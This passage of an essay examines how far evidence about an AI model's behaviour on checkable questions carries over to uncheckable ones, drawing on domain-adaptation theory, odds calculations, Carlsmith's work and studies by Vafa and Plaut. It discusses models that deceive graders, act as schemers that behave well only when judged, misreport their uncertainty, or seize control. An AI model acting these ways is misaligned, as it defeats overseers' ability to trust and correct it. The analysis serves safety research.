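This holds only for inputs of the same kind as the 3,000. If 5% of the questions that users ask are uncheckable, the clean record is compatible with failure on every one of them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

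0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%.

With three million clean checks instead of 3,000, that worst case falls only to 5.0%. The checks must also be fresh, because if developers retrain a model until it passes a fixed set of 3,000 questions, passing them no longer supports the 0.1% figure.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what it takes to carry a record over to a different kind of input. They call the inputs with labels the source and the new inputs the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as more unlabelled inputs become available, their result is

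target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ.

Any two rules that a model might have learned disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. Estimating it takes no labels, because it compares rules with each other and not with the right answers.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. It is small if some rule works well on both kinds of input, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the right answers on the target. Suppose the source error is 1% and half the distance is 4%. The target error is then at most 7% if λ is 2%, and at most 65% if λ is 60%. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these two cases. Ben-David and colleagues had in mind tasks such as adapting a spam filter to a new user,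 where it is reasonable to assume that λ is small.

For uncheckable inputs, even a λ of zero may not help. The rules "report the truth" and "give the answer that checkers accept" agree on all correctly checked inputs. If they disagree on 30% of the uncheckable ones, half the distance is at least 30%, so the bound can't guarantee an error rate below 30%. With a very flexible network, half the distance can reach 100%, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The network may still succeed, but any confidence in it has to come from something other than this theorem, such as evidence about its inductive bias.

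### Working the evidence in odds

Odds give a simple way to combine evidence about which rule a model learned. Someone starts with odds between two rules, then multiplies them by

(chance of the observation under rule A) / (chance of the observation under rule B).

If both rules give the same answer to every checkable question, this ratio is 1 each time, so even a million correct answers leave the odds unchanged. Those answers may well rule out other possibilities, such as a model that can't program, but they don't help to choose between these two rules.

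Conflict cases are far more informative. Suppose researchers record a model's answers to ten questions that nobody can judge, and the right answers become known a few years later. If the model reports what it knows, it should get 90% right, since its knowledge is imperfect. If it says what judges would have accepted, it should get only 20% right, the 20% allowing for cases where the researchers misjudged what judges would accept. Suppose the model gets nine of the ten right. If the cases are independent, the odds shift by

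(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.2⁹ × 0.8) ≈ 95,000.

| Right answers out of ten | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|
| 9 | 95,000 to 1 for reporting what it knows |
| 7 | 73 to 1 for reporting what it knows |
| 6 | 2 to 1 for reporting what it knows |
| 5 | 18 to 1 for saying what judges accept |

Even someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against honest reporting should end up at about 95 to 1 in favour after nine right answers. That makes honest reporting about 99% likely, but the model's next answer is less likely than that to be right, because a model that is certain to report what it knows is right only 90% of the time in this example.

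Ten cases can shift the odds that much only if they are independent and represent the questions that remain open. If all ten depended on the same mistaken theory, they would count as little more than one case, and one right answer shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Researchers should choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. If they collect cases afterwards, they may mostly find dramatic errors that came to light, or mostly successes that a developer wanted to publicize. The questions should also have been hard to judge for the same reason as the open ones. If the open questions are hard because the whole field is confused, a bug that a tired reviewer missed is a poor substitute.

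The hardest condition to meet is that the model shouldn't be able to tell which questions will be resolved. An honest model and one that tells the truth only when someone may later find out would both get about 90% of these ten cases right, so the cases don't change the odds between the two.

### Counting good behaviour too

Carlsmith complains that pessimists often treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence but not its good behaviour. One of his examples is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that behaved badly. He allows that someone may treat neither as evidence and use the bad cases only as illustrations, but he thinks anyone who treats the bad cases as evidence should do the same with the good ones.

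As a matter of probability, he is right. Suppose a pessimistic theory predicts bad behaviour in 40% of unfamiliar situations and an optimistic theory predicts it in 10%. Each bad case multiplies the odds for pessimism by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Each good case multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. After two bad cases and eight good ones, the odds have changed by

4² × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.62,

so the evidence slightly favours optimism. Someone who counted only the bad cases would think it favoured pessimism by 16 to 1.

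The charge is weaker when both theories predict good behaviour. A model that seeks approval and a schemer that expects to be graded both behave well wherever people can judge them. Good conduct there has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so pessimists can fairly give it little weight. But they should give just as little weight to many of the bad cases, since a careful schemer would not have produced Sydney's embarrassing conversations.

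### When there is no second try

Even perfectly fair counting doesn't settle what to do, because some mistakes can't be undone. Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want an AI not to seize control when it has a real opportunity. They can't test this directly without giving it that opportunity, and if it takes control they can't correct the error and try again. They therefore have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope its behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

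He doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. If an AI behaves safely on the first dangerous inputs it meets, that is evidence about the method. However, each later jump to new dangerous inputs is another first try.

Both of Carlsmith's examples come with evidence that is scarce for AI. People have long experience of how friends behave, including when nobody would find out, and the physics behind a moon landing can be tested piece by piece. He says developers may misjudge an AI's behaviour even on safe inputs, and the AI may try to undermine their tests. Safe inputs also get scarcer as AI systems become more capable, because a system that is good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations.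 But he points out that a flawed training signal might produce an AI that sometimes lies or cheats but would not try to take over.

The stakes determine how much confidence is enough. If a failure costs α times as much as a success gains, relying on the AI pays on average only when the chance of success is above

α / (1 + α).

That is 50% when α is 1, 99% when α is 99, and 99.9999% when α is a million. So some disagreements about whether to deploy an AI are disagreements about α.

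### How people judge where a model will succeed

Someone has to decide which past questions resemble a new one, and people's sense of resemblance comes from dealing with other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how well that sense works for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task.

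Their framework explains how a more capable model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users learn this and ask it only for arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its users see it handle the harder subject and trust it with all of mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of questions about the three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

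Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, and varied the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when the penalty suited users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% confident. It had the worst, 0.379, when the penalty suited a 99% threshold, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. People had become overconfident about GPT-4. In one case, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then got an almost identical problem wrong.

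The gap at the 99% threshold is small, and the comparison used a program trained on the participants' judgements in place of people. All the models are old, and users may since have learned more about how such models fail. But people misjudged where a model would succeed even though they could discover these mistakes by checking the answers. They can't do that on uncheckable inputs, so a feeling that the new question is "the same sort of thing" is a poor way to choose a reference class. It is better to ask what corrected the earlier answers and whether the same thing will correct this one.

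### Asking for help instead

A developer can also avoid relying on extrapolation by having the model abstain or ask for help. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that some shifts raise questions a model could not answer however well it was trained. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on surfaces that held only mugs and ingredients, and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants an agent in this position to notice its uncertainty, ask a supervisor, and do something safe while it waits.

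Plaut and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. When the agent asked for help, a mentor that knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. The best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. Another asked with a fixed chance at every step, so the longer an agent kept playing after missing the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change. Plaut calls the success moderate at best, and notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm.

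A simpler method may be enough for language-model agents. In another of Plaut's projects, the researchers told agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain may not ask about a question that it finds easy but people find hard. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. People should therefore use what they know about checkers, labels and search to decide in advance which kinds of question the agent should stop at, rather than rely only on the agent's confidence.

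The other difficulty is that the mentor in CoinRun knew where the coin was, whereas nobody knows the answer to an uncheckable question. Asking for help can still be useful, because the supervisor may be able to split the problem into parts that people can check, pay for a longer audit, or choose an action that can be reversed. If an assistant can't establish that its million-line program is safe, its user could ask for a smaller program that reviewers can read, or run the large one on a machine with no access to anything valuable. These options take time and money, and Plaut expects commercial pressure to deploy agents that nobody can properly supervise. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, such as when a doctor has to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.
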